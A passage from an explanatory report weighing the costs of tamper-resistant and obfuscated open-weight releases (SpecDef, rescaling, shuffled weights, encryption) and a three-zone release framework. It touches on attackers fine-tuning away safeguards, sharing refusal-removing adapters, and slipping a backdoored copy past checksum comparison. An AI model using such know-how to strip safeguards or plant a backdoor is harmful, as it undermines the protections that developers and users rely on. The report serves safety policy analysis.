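The most obvious loss for honest users is fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues count adapting models to languages and professions that large developers neglect as a benefit of open weights. SpecDef blocks this adaptation as well as attacks. An honest user could undo the disguise with the same tools as an attacker, but a small hospital or language project may not know that it needs to. Publishing a tool for honest users would also help attackers.

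Trained-in defenses can reduce a model's abilities even for people who never fine-tune it. When *TamperBench* applied its own versions of two defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, to two Llama models, the models' MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%. These figures may overstate the harm, because ordinary training on CTRL's data caused a similar drop, and T-Vaccine's designers may not have intended the model to be used before fine-tuning.

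Giving each user different weights also breaks ready-made adapters, including useful ones such as those for legal drafting. With a public reference copy, honest users could align their weights and share adapters again, but others could use the same copy to share adapters that remove refusals.

Rescaling can make quantization less accurate, and quantization is what lets people run large models on cheap hardware. Many quantization methods store a group of weights as small whole numbers with one shared scale. Suppose a group contains 0.3, −0.7 and 0.5, and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, the method stores 3, −7 and 5 and loses nothing. If the group also contains a weight of 700, the scale has to be 100, and the three small weights all round to zero. Weights multiplied by a million may not fit in float16, a common 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. By contrast,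 engineers already use rotation to make quantization more accurate.

Some schemes also make the model larger or slower. Treating every layer with SpecDef more than doubled the size of a small model, and TaylorMLP made models about four to nine times as slow. Shuffling and most rotations do neither, because they only replace the numbers in existing tables.

Researchers who study how models work need weights and activations they can read and compare. If one team finds that hidden unit 512 in some layer responds to medical text, another team with a shuffled copy will find something unrelated at that position. A tool trained to interpret one copy's activations won't work on a rotated copy. Teams could still do this research by agreeing on a reference copy or aligning their copies first, though this would be inconvenient. Encryption or secure hardware would stop the research unless the developer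 gave researchers separate access. Either would also prevent the independent audits for bias and hidden flaws that Tse and colleagues count among the main benefits of openness.

Distributing different copies also complicates the simplest check on a downloaded file, which is to compare checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes it. When everyone downloads the same model, the developer can publish one checksum, and users can check their copies against it and against each other's. If there are 1,000 different copies, each has its own checksum. The developer can sign each copy to prove where it came from, but users can no longer confirm that they received the same model as everyone else. Someone who controlled the release process could give one organization a copy with a backdoor, and comparing checksums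 wouldn't reveal it.

Distributing different copies of a model also takes more storage. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hosting site would need 16 terabytes to keep 1,000 different copies. The site could instead create each copy on request, but it still couldn't serve one stored file to everyone.

### How risk-management guidance rates these methods

In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues give tamper resistance an important role but don't treat it as solved. They write that worst-case tests should cover the full range of tampering methods, not just fine-tuning, and that current safeguards typically fail across this range. They cite the retests of TAR and RepNoise as a warning that evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. According to them, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes tamper-resistant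 training as promising but so far hard to make robust.

The framework has three zones. Developers can release a model openly in the green zone, should restrict or stage its release in the yellow zone, and should suspend its release in the red zone. A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards. Obfuscation that an attacker can easily undo therefore shouldn't move a model from yellow to green. Under the framework, developers should also report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

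The framework rates filtering dangerous material from training data as one of the most durable technical measures available. Its assessment of encrypted parameters and keys held by graphics processors is more cautious, as these have not been demonstrated at frontier scale. The framework doesn't discuss shuffled, rescaled or individually randomized weights as a separate kind of safeguard.

Casper and colleagues are more skeptical of hardware and cryptographic methods. They expect that locking models to approved hardware will help safety only in niche applications, because it requires specialized equipment that smaller developers may be unable to afford. Homomorphic encryption could let a developer publish an encrypted model and control who can encrypt inputs for it, but practical systems handle only tens of millions of parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model is 80 to 800 times as large.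 They don't count either method as an open-weight release in the usual sense, but discuss both as possible intermediate stages before one.

For models in the yellow zone, the framework recommends controlling access before the weights become public. Its example is GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework. Because the model could be misused, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers. It published the weights only after finishing the safety evaluations.
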